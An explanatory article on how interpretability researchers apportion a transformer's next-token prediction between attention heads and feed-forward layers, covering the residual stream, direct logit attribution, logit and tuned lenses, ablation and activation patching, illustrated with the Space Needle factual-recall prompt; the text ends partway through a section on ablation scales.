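# The roles of feed-forward layers and attention heads in language model predictions

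## How a transformer turns text into a next-token prediction

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next piece of it. A chatbot writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece and appending a likely one to the text. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer consists mostly of attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, and feed-forward layers (FFNs, or MLPs in many papers), which transform the information at each place separately.

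Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have tried to work out how much each component contributes to a given prediction. Their findings are often summarized as "feed-forward layers store facts and attention routes them". Part of that summary is true of any transformer by construction. The rest is a claim about what the weights learn in training, which only experiments can test. Telling the two parts apart requires some knowledge of how a transformer works, which is easiest to see on a single prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) opened *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* with the Space Needle example because GPT models reliably continue such a prompt with "Seattle".

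### From text to vectors

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". For simplicity, we will treat every word of the Space Needle prompt as one token, which gives eight positions, with "Needle" at position 3 and "of" at position 8.

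An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the vector for the token at each position. The length of these vectors, d, is the width of the model, which is 2,880 in gpt-oss-120b, an openly released model from 2025. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the position itself, whereas most newer models encode position later by rotating vectors inside the attention computation.

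At this point the vector at position 8 represents only the word "of", so it would be the same for any other eight-word prompt ending in "of". But the model must predict "Seattle" from this position.

### The layer update

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Each layer adds two vectors to the one already at each position:

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

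Here l is the layer number, from 1 to the last layer, L. The vector at a given position after layer l is x(l), and x(0) is the embedding. The layer's attention output at that position is the sum of the outputs of its H heads, a(l) = h(l,1) + … + h(l,H). Its FFN output is m(l). All these vectors have length d, so the model can add them.

Writing the update out for every layer gives

x(L) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

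The final vector is thus a sum. In gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers of 64 heads, the sum has 2,304 terms from heads, 36 from FFNs and one from the embedding. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running sum the residual stream and proposed treating it as a communication channel. The residual stream does no processing itself; components take their input from it and add their output to it, and each output stays there unless a later one cancels it. They mainly studied tiny transformers without FFNs, because they had made little progress in understanding FFNs, but the algebra is the same with FFNs included. Researchers still write the computation this way, for instance in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026).

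The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling that keeps training stable. Current models normalise a copy of the residual vector before each attention block and each FFN. They subtract the mean of its entries, divide by their standard deviation, and apply a learned scale and shift, though many skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that this step is linear if one treats the divisor as a constant, so many analyses fold it into the neighbouring weights and drop it from the notation.

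### What a head computes

An attention head uses four learned matrices, WQ, WK, WV and WO, to determine which positions to draw on and what information to take from them. At position 8, for example, the head multiplies the vector there by WQ to get a query, and multiplies the vector at every position from 1 to 8 by WK to get a key for each. Each position's score is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each of these two vectors. A softmax exponentiates the eight scores and divides each result by their total, which gives attention weights that are positive and sum to 1. The architecture masks out later positions, so a token never draws on text that comes after it.

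In an invented example, if "Needle" scores 3 and the other seven positions score 0, "Needle" gets a weight of about 0.74 and each of the others gets about 0.04.

The head also multiplies each position's vector by WV to get a value. It averages the values using the attention weights, and WO maps the result back to length d:

h = (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₈v₈) WO

where αⱼ is the attention weight on position j and vⱼ the value from that position. With most of the weight on "Needle", the head adds to the residual stream at "of" a vector that depends mostly on what was in the stream at "Needle".

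In gpt-oss-120b, queries, keys and values have 64 numbers each, compared with 2,880 in the residual stream, so a head picks up only a small part of the information there. The learned weights WV and WO can also change that information as the head moves it, so the common term "copying" is a little loose. WQ and WK determine which positions a head attends to, and WV and WO determine what it moves from them. These two functions are separable.

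### What an FFN computes

The FFN takes the vector at one position, after attention has added its part, and passes it through two matrices with a nonlinear function σ in between:

m = σ((x + a) W_in) W_out

The matrix W_in expands the vector from d numbers to more, traditionally 4d, each of which is called a neuron. In the simplest version, σ sets negative numbers to zero, so a neuron is active only when the input matches its weights well enough. W_out then converts the result back to d numbers. Without σ, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the layer could not respond to some inputs and not others.

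The same computation can also be written as a sum over neurons. Each neuron has a vector of input weights, its FFN key, and a vector of output weights, its FFN value. The layer's output is the sum of the FFN values, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention. The terms come from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), who found in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that individual neurons detect patterns in the text. Even the modest model they examined, with 16 layers and a width of 1,024, had 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in all.

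The FFN uses the same weights at all eight positions but processes each position's vector separately. At "of", it can use only the information from "Needle" that attention has already added to that position's vector.

### From the last vector to "Seattle"

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at position 8, normalises it once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit. The logit of "Seattle" is the dot product of the final vector with the column for "Seattle", so it is high when the two point in similar directions. A softmax over the whole vocabulary turns the logits, written z, into probabilities:

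p(Seattle) = exp(z_Seattle) / sum of exp(z_t) over every token t

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the logit of "Seattle" is 2 higher than that of "Portland", "Seattle" is about 7.4 times as probable, whatever the two logits are.

### Where the parameters are

In the classic layout, each layer has four attention matrices. Each matrix has d × d entries across all heads, for a total of 4d² parameters. The FFN has two matrices with d × 4d entries each, for a total of 8d². By this count, FFNs hold two-thirds of the parameters in the layers, and Geva and Schuster's group cited this figure to argue that researchers had neglected FFNs.

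Model designs are still similar to GPT-2, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, but several later changes affect FFNs. Gated FFNs compute two projections of the input and multiply them together, so that one acts as an adjustable filter on the other. Mixture-of-experts models replace the single FFN in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Some models, such as GPT-J, run attention and the FFN in parallel, so the FFN's input is x(l−1) without the a(l) of the same layer.

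The mixture-of-experts design has shifted the parameter split further toward feed-forward layers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 114.71 billion feed-forward parameters and 0.96 billion attention parameters for the larger model. Each layer of that model has 128 experts and uses 4 of them per token. Dividing the published totals by the number of layers gives the following comparison.

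| Parameters per layer | Attention | FFN | FFN to attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic layout | 4d² | 8d² | 2 to 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, all weights | 3.2d² | 384d² | about 120 to 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, weights in use for one token | 3.2d² | 12d² | about 3.7 to 1 |

Attention has shrunk slightly because groups of heads now share their keys and values (gpt-oss has 64 sets of queries and 8 of keys and values), but nearly all of the change comes from the experts. This is not unusual. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 256 experts per layer for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2, and in the model that *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) documents, experts account for 29.8 of 31.7 billion parameters. The ratio for the weights in use better reflects what goes into a single prediction, and it has changed much less than the totals suggest. Neither ratio is evidence about function, because a component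 with many parameters has room to store a lot but may not do so, and a given prediction may not depend on it.

A few recent models also change the layer equation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with a new kind of residual connection. Raschka explains in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that it replaces the single residual stream with four parallel streams and learned mixing between them. The smallest Gemma 4 models add a third term to each layer after the FFN, a vector specific to the current token. An analysis that splits the final vector into only head and FFN contributions would miss this term.

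### What the design settles

In a standard transformer, only attention can move information between positions. The embedding, the FFNs, the normalisation and the unembedding all work on one position at a time. If every head were removed from the model, the vector at position 8 of "The Space Needle is in the city of" would start as the embedding of "of" and pass through 48 FFNs without receiving anything from positions 1 to 7. Even if those FFNs stored many facts about Seattle, the prediction would be the same as after any other text of that length ending in "of". At best, the model would have learned which words tend to follow "of" in general.

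So attention routes because nothing else can. An experiment that shows information about the subject travelling to the last position through attention has confirmed the wiring diagram, and what it can add is which heads do the moving, at which layers, and what they move. (Some recent models need a wider version of the rule. Of the 101 entries in an online gallery of model designs that Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, tallied, 15 include linear-attention or similar recurrent layers and 7 include Mamba or related recurrent layers, all of which also mix positions.)

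The architecture does not determine where "Seattle" comes from. An FFN at "Needle" might turn the name into a vector that already includes the city, which a head then carries to "of". Or a head might carry over only the building's identity, and an FFN at "of" might supply the city. Or the head's own WV and WO might map the building to the city in transit, with no FFN needed for this step. All three satisfy the layer equation and use attention for routing, but they differ in where the fact is stored. A model could use a mixture, or different routes for different facts. Experiments must therefore determine whether heads store knowledge as well as move it, and what FFNs do besides store facts. In their study of factual recall, Geva and colleagues found heads whose weights encode links between subjects and their attributes, so heads may store some knowledge.

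### Facts as test cases

To study such questions, researchers need many prompts with a known answer and a regular structure. They usually break a fact into a subject (Space Needle), a relation (located in) and an attribute (Seattle), which some papers call the "object". The prompt states the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the attribute as its next token. Because no token can draw on later text, the last subject token, "Needle", is the first position at which the model can have the whole name.

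Many of the experiments take their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test methods for changing a fact inside a model. It has 21,919 records, covering 20,391 subjects but only 749 attributes. The facts come from ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts and hand-written sentence templates, and their subjects and attributes are entries in the database Wikidata. A template such as "{} plays the sport of" becomes a prompt when "LeBron James" fills the gap. Each record pairs the true attribute with a false one for the edit to insert. It also includes two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the true attribute. For example, a neighbour of the Eiffel Tower might be the Louvre, which is also in Paris. After an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model should predict Rome for the paraphrases too, but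 still predict Paris for the Louvre.

Studies of recall, unlike studies of editing, normally keep only the prompts that a model gets right. Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue CounterFact prompts, kept the texts in which it named the correct attribute before any other capitalised word, and sampled 1,000 of them. Even on these, the model gave the correct token an average probability of 27.0%. Geva and colleagues used the same procedure and got 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. They count the predicted token as the attribute even when it is only the start of a word, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

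This selection keeps the experiments clean but limits them to a narrow kind of prediction. The prompts are short, the answer is a name or a common noun, and the experiments exclude cases where the model fails. Meng and colleagues note that they did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and a result about where GPT-2 XL retrieves "Seattle" may not apply to how a model continues a proof or a line of code.

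## Splitting the output score among layers and heads

The final vector x(L) at "of" is a sum with one term per component, and the logit of "Seattle" is a dot product with that vector, so the logit splits into one number per component. Researchers call this split direct logit attribution (DLA). It takes one run of the model and no training, and it follows from the residual-stream algebra of Elhage and colleagues.

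### Deriving the shares

The only obstacle is the final normalisation. Let u be the unembedding column for "Seattle", and let γ and s be the normalisation's learned scale and its divisor. The mean subtraction and the learned shift cause no trouble, so the formula leaves them out:

z_Seattle = u · (γ ⊙ x(L)) / s

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The divisor s depends on the whole vector, and so on all the components at once. DLA takes the value of s from the actual run and treats it as a constant. A component with output c then has the share

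share(c) = u · (γ ⊙ c) / s

and the shares add up to the logit.

A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so its share splits further into eight numbers, one for each source token in the Space Needle prompt. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use this split to compare how much each head draws from an operator's instructions and from a user's message. An FFN's share splits in the same way into one number per neuron. The split by source token is easy to misread because, by the middle layers, the vector at "Needle" already contains information from "Space". A large share from position 3 therefore does not come from the word "Needle" alone.

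Shares of a single logit can also mislead, because a component that raises every logit equally gets a positive share without changing the prediction. Many analyses therefore replace u with the difference between two tokens' columns, such as the column for "Seattle" minus the column for "Paris". The shares then add up to the log-odds between the two tokens, and a component that lowers the "Paris" logit without changing the "Seattle" logit also gets a positive share.

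A component's share depends on the choice of the second token. For example, a component that promotes city names in general has a share near zero when the second token is "Paris" and a large share when it is "the".

### Seattle against Paris

Suppose that a tiny model has two heads and one FFN, with these invented contributions to the difference between "Seattle" and "Paris":

| Component | Before normalisation | Share, with s = 2 |
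|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Head A | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Head B | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| FFN | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Total | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The log-odds are 3.1, so the odds favor "Seattle" by about 22 to 1. The two attention heads together contribute 1.5 of the 3.1, or 48%. If we ignore the signs and add the sizes of all the contributions, the heads account for 2.7 of 4.3, or 63%. A published percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which sum was used.

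If head A is removed and the scale stays the same, the log-odds fall by 2.1, to 1.0. But removing the head changes the final vector, and therefore its scale. If s drops to 1.6, the remaining 2.0 becomes 1.25, so the log-odds fall by only 1.85.

This error can be large in real models. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, subtracted each head's output from the final vector of GPT-2 Small, recomputed the normalisation, and compared the result with DLA. The average discrepancy was about 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. They scored only the correct token's logit, so some of the discrepancy may be a shift that other tokens' logits share. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to work without normalisation, the discrepancy vanished, as it mathematically must.

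Some components affect predictions mainly by changing the normalisation scale. Baroni and colleagues studied three neurons in the last FFN of GPT-2 Medium that affect all logits about equally. Replacing their activations with averages worsened the original model's predictions but had no effect in the version without normalisation. DLA on a logit difference would attribute almost nothing to such neurons, although they help to set the model's confidence.

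One remedy is to recompute the normalisation for every component. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, did this for Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 1,057 components, counting the embedding, each head and each FFN. They compared prompts that forbade the right answer with prompts that forbade a wrong one. They swapped each component's output from one prompt into the final sum for the other and measured the change in log-odds. Swapping the top 35 components (28 heads and 7 FFNs) was enough to suppress the answer fully.

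### Reading the stream before the last layer

DLA scores each term of the sum, whereas the logit lens (2020) scores the running total. The lens takes the residual stream after a given layer, normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding, as if the remaining layers added nothing. In the invented example, if the components are added in the table's order and the scale stays at 2, the readings are 0.2, 2.3, 1.7 and 3.1. In practice, the lens uses each intermediate vector's own scale, so the differences between successive readings only roughly match the DLA shares.

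A reading shows that information is present in a vector, but not that the model uses it. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. The model may also rely on information that never appears as a top token.

The lens also fails on some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it works reasonably well on GPT-2, but on a sample passage it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. Even where the lens's predictions look sensible, they can be biased. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, a 160-million-parameter model differed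 from a 12-billion-parameter model in the same family by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. The logit lens leaves out what later layers add, which is not zero on average. Layers may also represent the same feature along different directions, which would make the unembedding inaccurate for earlier ones. Their tuned lens corrects for both by replacing x(l) with A·x(l) + b before applying the logit lens. They train a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer to make the reading match the model's final probabilities, while keeping the model's own weights frozen. This reduced the bias and brought the readings closer to the final output.

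A tuned lens can show "Seattle" at layer 10 because A has learned to do part of what the later layers do. This is good evidence that the answer can be predicted from the vector, but weaker evidence that some component has already written the answer in the form used to compute the output. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) avoids trained lenses because using one requires understanding the lens as well as the model.

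Recent comparisons differ on whether the tuned lens improves on the logit lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated a logit-lens analysis with tuned lenses on 100 prompts and found little difference, though it used only one training seed. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the tuned lens showed common words as the top predictions in early layers, but the logit lens did not. A check on the tuned lens supported its result. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose the layer at which adding a vector to the residual stream would change the output most. The tuned lens corrected a faulty last-layer reading in a Qwen model. But in Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens found the best or nearly the best layer for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so for only one. A plausible reason is that steering, like the logit lens, depends on what already lines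 up with the output.

### Gains in logit and gains in probability

The component that adds the most to a token's logit may not add the most to its probability. Suppose the log-odds of "Seattle" against all other tokens combined start at −6. One component raises the logit of "Seattle" by 4, a later one raises it by 3, and neither changes the other logits. The first component raises the probability of "Seattle" from about 0.2% to 12%, and the second raises it from 12% to 73%.

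| | Gain in logit | Gain in log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier component | 4 | 3.9 | 0.2% to 12% |
| Later component | 3 | 1.8 | 12% to 73% |

The earlier component matters more when measured by logit or log-probability, but the later one matters about five times as much when measured by probability. Without the earlier component, the later one would have raised the probability only from 0.2% to 5%. Scores based on probability depend on what is already in the residual stream, so they tend to be higher for components that come later.

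Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, use the gain in log-probability as their score:

score(v) = log p(Seattle | x + v) − log p(Seattle | x)

where v is the component's output and x is the residual stream just before it. Both probabilities come from reading an intermediate vector through the unembedding, so the score inherits the weaknesses of the logit lens. Scores for successive layers add up to the total change in log-probability, while scores for individual neurons do so only approximately.

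To compare scores, Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the ten FFN neurons that ranked highest by each score. In Llama-7B, this lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 21.5% to 9.2% with their score, to 10.0% with the gain in probability, and to 10.8% with a score close to DLA. These differences are small. The scores differed more in the depth of their top neurons. The top neurons by gain in probability were all in layers 23 to 31, while those by the other two scores included some as early as layer 17.

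When the answer was a language, the neuron scores in Llama-7B added up to 6.7 for attention and 2.5 for FFNs. When it was a number, the totals were 2.4 for attention and 6.5 for FFNs. So even with the same model and the same score, the balance between attention and FFNs depends on the kind of answer.

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied the same score to GPT-J and Qwen3-8B. Zeroing the top 1% of neurons reduced accuracy on related facts by over 90%, compared with less than 10% for a random 1%. These neurons clearly matter, but the division between attention and FFN is partly a convention in GPT-J, because the two run in parallel and the score still counts attention first.

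### What a direct share leaves out

DLA counts only what a component adds to the vector at the last position. An FFN at "Needle" adds nothing there, so its share is zero, even if it turned the building's name into its city. DLA instead attributes the contribution to the head that carries the city to "of", and would attribute the same amount to a head that mapped the building to the city using its own weights. It can reveal an FFN at "of" that supplies "Seattle", but it can't distinguish between these two kinds of head. It also misses the effect that a component at the last position has by activating later ones.

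Early layers are a further problem for DLA because they may not write in the coordinates that the unembedding reads. In Oskin's test of a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 Small architecture, DLA gave the later half of the layers about twice as much credit as the earlier half. But removing the 16 top-ranked components had nearly the same effect for each half, changing 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier.

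Components can also cancel one another. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model in which six heads in the third layer remove about 90% of what one first-layer head has written. When they kept the early head's output out of the six heads' value inputs, most of the erasure stopped, so the later heads were responding to that output. DLA still lists the early output and its removal as two separate shares with opposite signs. In the invented example, head B's −0.6 could be evidence against "Seattle" or the removal of part of what head A wrote, and DLA would give the same number in either case.

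Janiak and colleagues then built prompts for which DLA gives misleading results. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". According to DLA, the early head raised the score of "bottom" relative to "top". But its share hardly changed when they fed it unrelated text, so it could not have been responding to the text about the cupboard. The shares of other heads with large contributions did change. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different answers and adding activation patching, which also captures indirect effects.

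Many contributions cancel each other out, so the number of components that seem important depends heavily on how contributions are added up. Oskin split a model into 46,080 FFN neurons and attention channels (a channel is one of the 64 entries of a head's value vector). A median of 53 of them reached 90% of the net contribution to a predicted token, but it took 23,971 to reach 90% of the total when signs were ignored. The choice of unit also matters, since counting whole heads instead of channels raised attention's apparent share from 27% to 45%.

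### How recent studies use and check it

DLA was still a common first measurement in 2026. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies it to prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. With the final normalisation held fixed, the FFNs in every late layer raised the forbidden word's score, whether or not the model obeyed. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) avoids the normalisation problem by training models without normalisation. FFNs supplied 88–99% of the correct logit on modular addition, but attention supplied about 60% in a mixture-of-experts model on another arithmetic task. These figures come from tiny models on artificial tasks, and the differences shrank in models with normalisation.

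Other studies compare the shares with a second measurement. Oskin removed the top-ranked components and found that the target logit fell by only 42–50% of the sum of their shares, because the remaining components partly compensated. Removal also changes the final scale, so Oskin measured damage by the gap between the target and its strongest competitor. In GPT-2, raw logits had given the impossible result that the overall effect was opposite in sign to the prediction.

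Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 two-layer models to sort elliptic curves, a type of equation from number theory, into two classes. DLA identified the last FFN as important, with an average contribution 7.5 times that of a single head. DLA was less useful for choosing neurons within that FFN. The few neurons with the largest direct weights on the answer separated the classes no better than chance. With 20 neurons, the attribution score reached 0.956 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier trained on neuron activations reached 0.992.

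Zeng and colleagues test their attributions by editing the heads they identify. They pick out heads that draw more on a conflicting user message than on the operator's instructions, then strengthen the value vectors from the instructions and weaken those from the message. In one test, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B followed the operator's instruction from 4.9% to 92.0%. The result shows that DLA is useful for choosing where to intervene, but it does not confirm the individual shares, because the edits also affect later layers and every later word of the reply, and DLA does not measure those effects.

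## Removing or replacing a component to measure its effect

Direct logit attribution divides up the result of a single run. To find out how a component acts through others, researchers change its output during a run, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the new prediction with the original. An FFN at "Needle" always has a direct share of zero, but if changing its output stops the model from predicting "Seattle", the prediction depended on that FFN.

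McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use three terms from causal analysis to describe the effect of changing a component. The total effect is the change in the output when all later components can respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output, and the indirect effect is the part that passes through later components. If the final normalisation is held fixed, the direct effect of setting a component's output to zero is the negative of the contribution that direct logit attribution (DLA) assigns to it.

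### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros to show how the model performs without that term in the sum. But a component may never output zeros in normal use. If a head adds much the same vector on every text, later layers can depend on that vector, and zeroing the head disrupts them even if the head's output carries nothing specific to the prompt.

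Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many texts. This keeps the part of the output that stays the same across texts, so it measures how much the prediction depends on what the component adds for this particular prompt.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it produced on some other text. The replacement is a value the component actually produces, but it brings in information from the other text, and a single replacement can give an unrepresentative result. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found large differences between them.

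### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a deliberately chosen second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other, overwrites one activation with the saved value, and measures how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change.

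The experiment can only find components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre identifies components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence would identify those that respond to the language. A component that represents "the answer is a place" would behave the same way for both landmarks, so swapping them wouldn't reveal it.

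The direction of the copy also affects what the experiment tests. Suppose the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore "Rome". Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether "Rome" depends on the clean activation it replaces. Heimersheim and Nanda call these two directions denoising and noising, and stress that their results need not be symmetric.

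In a toy model that predicts "Prize" after "Nobel Peace", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. Restoring the neuron's output alone recovers it, because that output already includes the head's contribution, but restoring the head's output alone does not.

### One effect shared by two components

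Suppose two components, A and B, together raise the log-odds of "Seattle" by 3. If either alone can produce the whole effect, removing only one changes nothing because the other is still there, and restoring only one in a run where both are corrupted recovers all 3. If the effect requires both, removing one loses all 3, and restoring only one recovers nothing.

| How A and B combine | Loss from removing one | Gain from restoring one | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
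|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| The effect requires both | 3 | 0 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Each adds 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to divide a joint result among components. It is the average amount the result rises when a component is added, taken over every order in which the components could be added. Suppose A and B together raise the result by 3. If either is enough for the full effect, adding A raises the result by 3 when A comes first and by 0 when it comes second. If the effect requires both, adding A raises the result by 0 when A comes first and by 3 when it comes second. A and B each get a value of 1.5 in both cases, so the values don't show whether removing one of them would lower the result.

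The interaction column does distinguish the cases. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, define it for two components as

interaction = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

A positive interaction between two components means that removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Larger sets also have interactions among three or more components, and the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test.

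*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalises the pattern to whole networks of such connections. Noising recovers every connection when the effect requires all of them, but misses some when any one is enough. Denoising does the opposite, and both methods recover connections whose effects add together. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the effect patching assigns to a single component already includes such interactions. In GPT-2 Small, they found components that patching missed and others whose importance it inflated, because the components' effects depended on the state of the rest of the model.

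### The three runs of causal tracing

Meng and colleagues studied factual recall with a version of denoising called causal tracing. It requires only one prompt because it corrupts that prompt with random noise.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, so the model usually loses the answer.
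3. In the restoration run, the noise stays in place, but the researcher sets one activation back to its clean value and lets all later computation proceed from there.

With P for the probability in the clean run, P* in the corrupted run and P*ᵣ in the restoration run,

total effect = P(Seattle) − P*(Seattle)

indirect effect = P*ᵣ(Seattle) − P*(Seattle)

These terms refer here to the effect of corrupting the subject, whereas McGrath and colleagues use them for the effect of changing a component. Across the 1,000 facts tested, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct token in GPT-2 XL to 8.4%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. The indirect effects of different states do not add up to the total effect, because the state in one layer contains most of what was in the state below it.

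### Tracing a route between components

An ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Path patching limits the change to one chosen connection, so a later component receives the altered output of an earlier one while everything else receives the original. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two arrangements that look alike in ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects the model's output only through component B. In the second, A affects the model's output directly, while B takes A's output as input and boosts or dampens the result. Patching the direct path from A to the model's output has an effect only in the second.

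Meng and colleagues used a related method to test whether a restored state has its effect through the FFNs at that position. They restored the state but kept the outputs of those FFNs at their corrupted values. If the restoration then no longer helps, it must have worked through those FFNs.

Attention knockout cuts the connection between two positions. To stop position 8 from attending to position 3 in a given layer, Geva and colleagues set the corresponding entry of the attention mask to minus infinity in every head:

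M(8,3) = −∞

The model adds the mask to the attention scores before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so position 3 gets no weight, and the other weights grow so that all the weights still sum to 1. In the earlier invented example, blocking "Needle" raises the weight of each of the other seven positions from about 0.04 to about 0.14. The head therefore loses the information from "Needle" and takes in more from the other positions.

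Geva and colleagues blocked these connections in windows of 9 layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J, and measured the drop in the answer's probability. They point out that causal tracing tests which states contain the necessary information, while knockout tests where that information moves. Even when the connection from "Needle" to "of" is knocked out, information from "Needle" can still reach "of" through "is" or "city".

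### Gradient approximations

Patching every component of a large model takes many runs. With one run per head and per FFN, gpt-oss-120b would need 2,340 for a single pair of prompts, before any split by position. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients:

estimated effect = (c_source − c_destination) · g

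Here c_source and c_destination are the component's outputs in the source and destination runs, and g is the gradient of the chosen metric with respect to that output in the destination run. The estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between c_destination and c_source.

Interactions between components break that assumption. Let a and b represent the states of two components, from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (intact). The effect is 3(a + b − ab) if either component is enough, and 3ab if both are required. In the intact model, the gradient with respect to a is 0 for the first function and 3 for the second. In the fully corrupted model, these values are swapped. The gradient in this example equals the effect of actually patching the component, so attribution patching misses the same effects as patching in a single direction.

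Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the actual value, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two values. If a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the method assigns 1.5 to each under either function, as the Shapley value does. It avoids relying on a single point where the gradient may be flat, but it does not distinguish the two cases. Meng and colleagues tried integrated gradients on factual recall and found causal tracing more informative.

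### How the settings change the result

Even with a fixed method, several choices can change the conclusion. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated published experiments under different settings.

They first varied the replacement value. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, they patched FFN outputs in GPT-2 XL after corrupting the subject with noise or swapping in another subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but with swapped subjects the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper peak.

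A possible reason is that noise creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Zhang and Nanda tested this on indirect object identification (IOI), a task that researchers often use with GPT-2 Small. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the last position, with an average attention weight of 0.58, and copy the name to the output. Swapping the names reversed their roles but left this behaviour intact. Adding noise to the second "John" split the heads' attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers' attention recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

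Zero, mean and resample ablation have a related problem. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every replacement value on a scale. Their task is to judge a statement true or false, and each true statement has a false partner. On the scale, +1 is a neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the partner, and 0 is the midpoint:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

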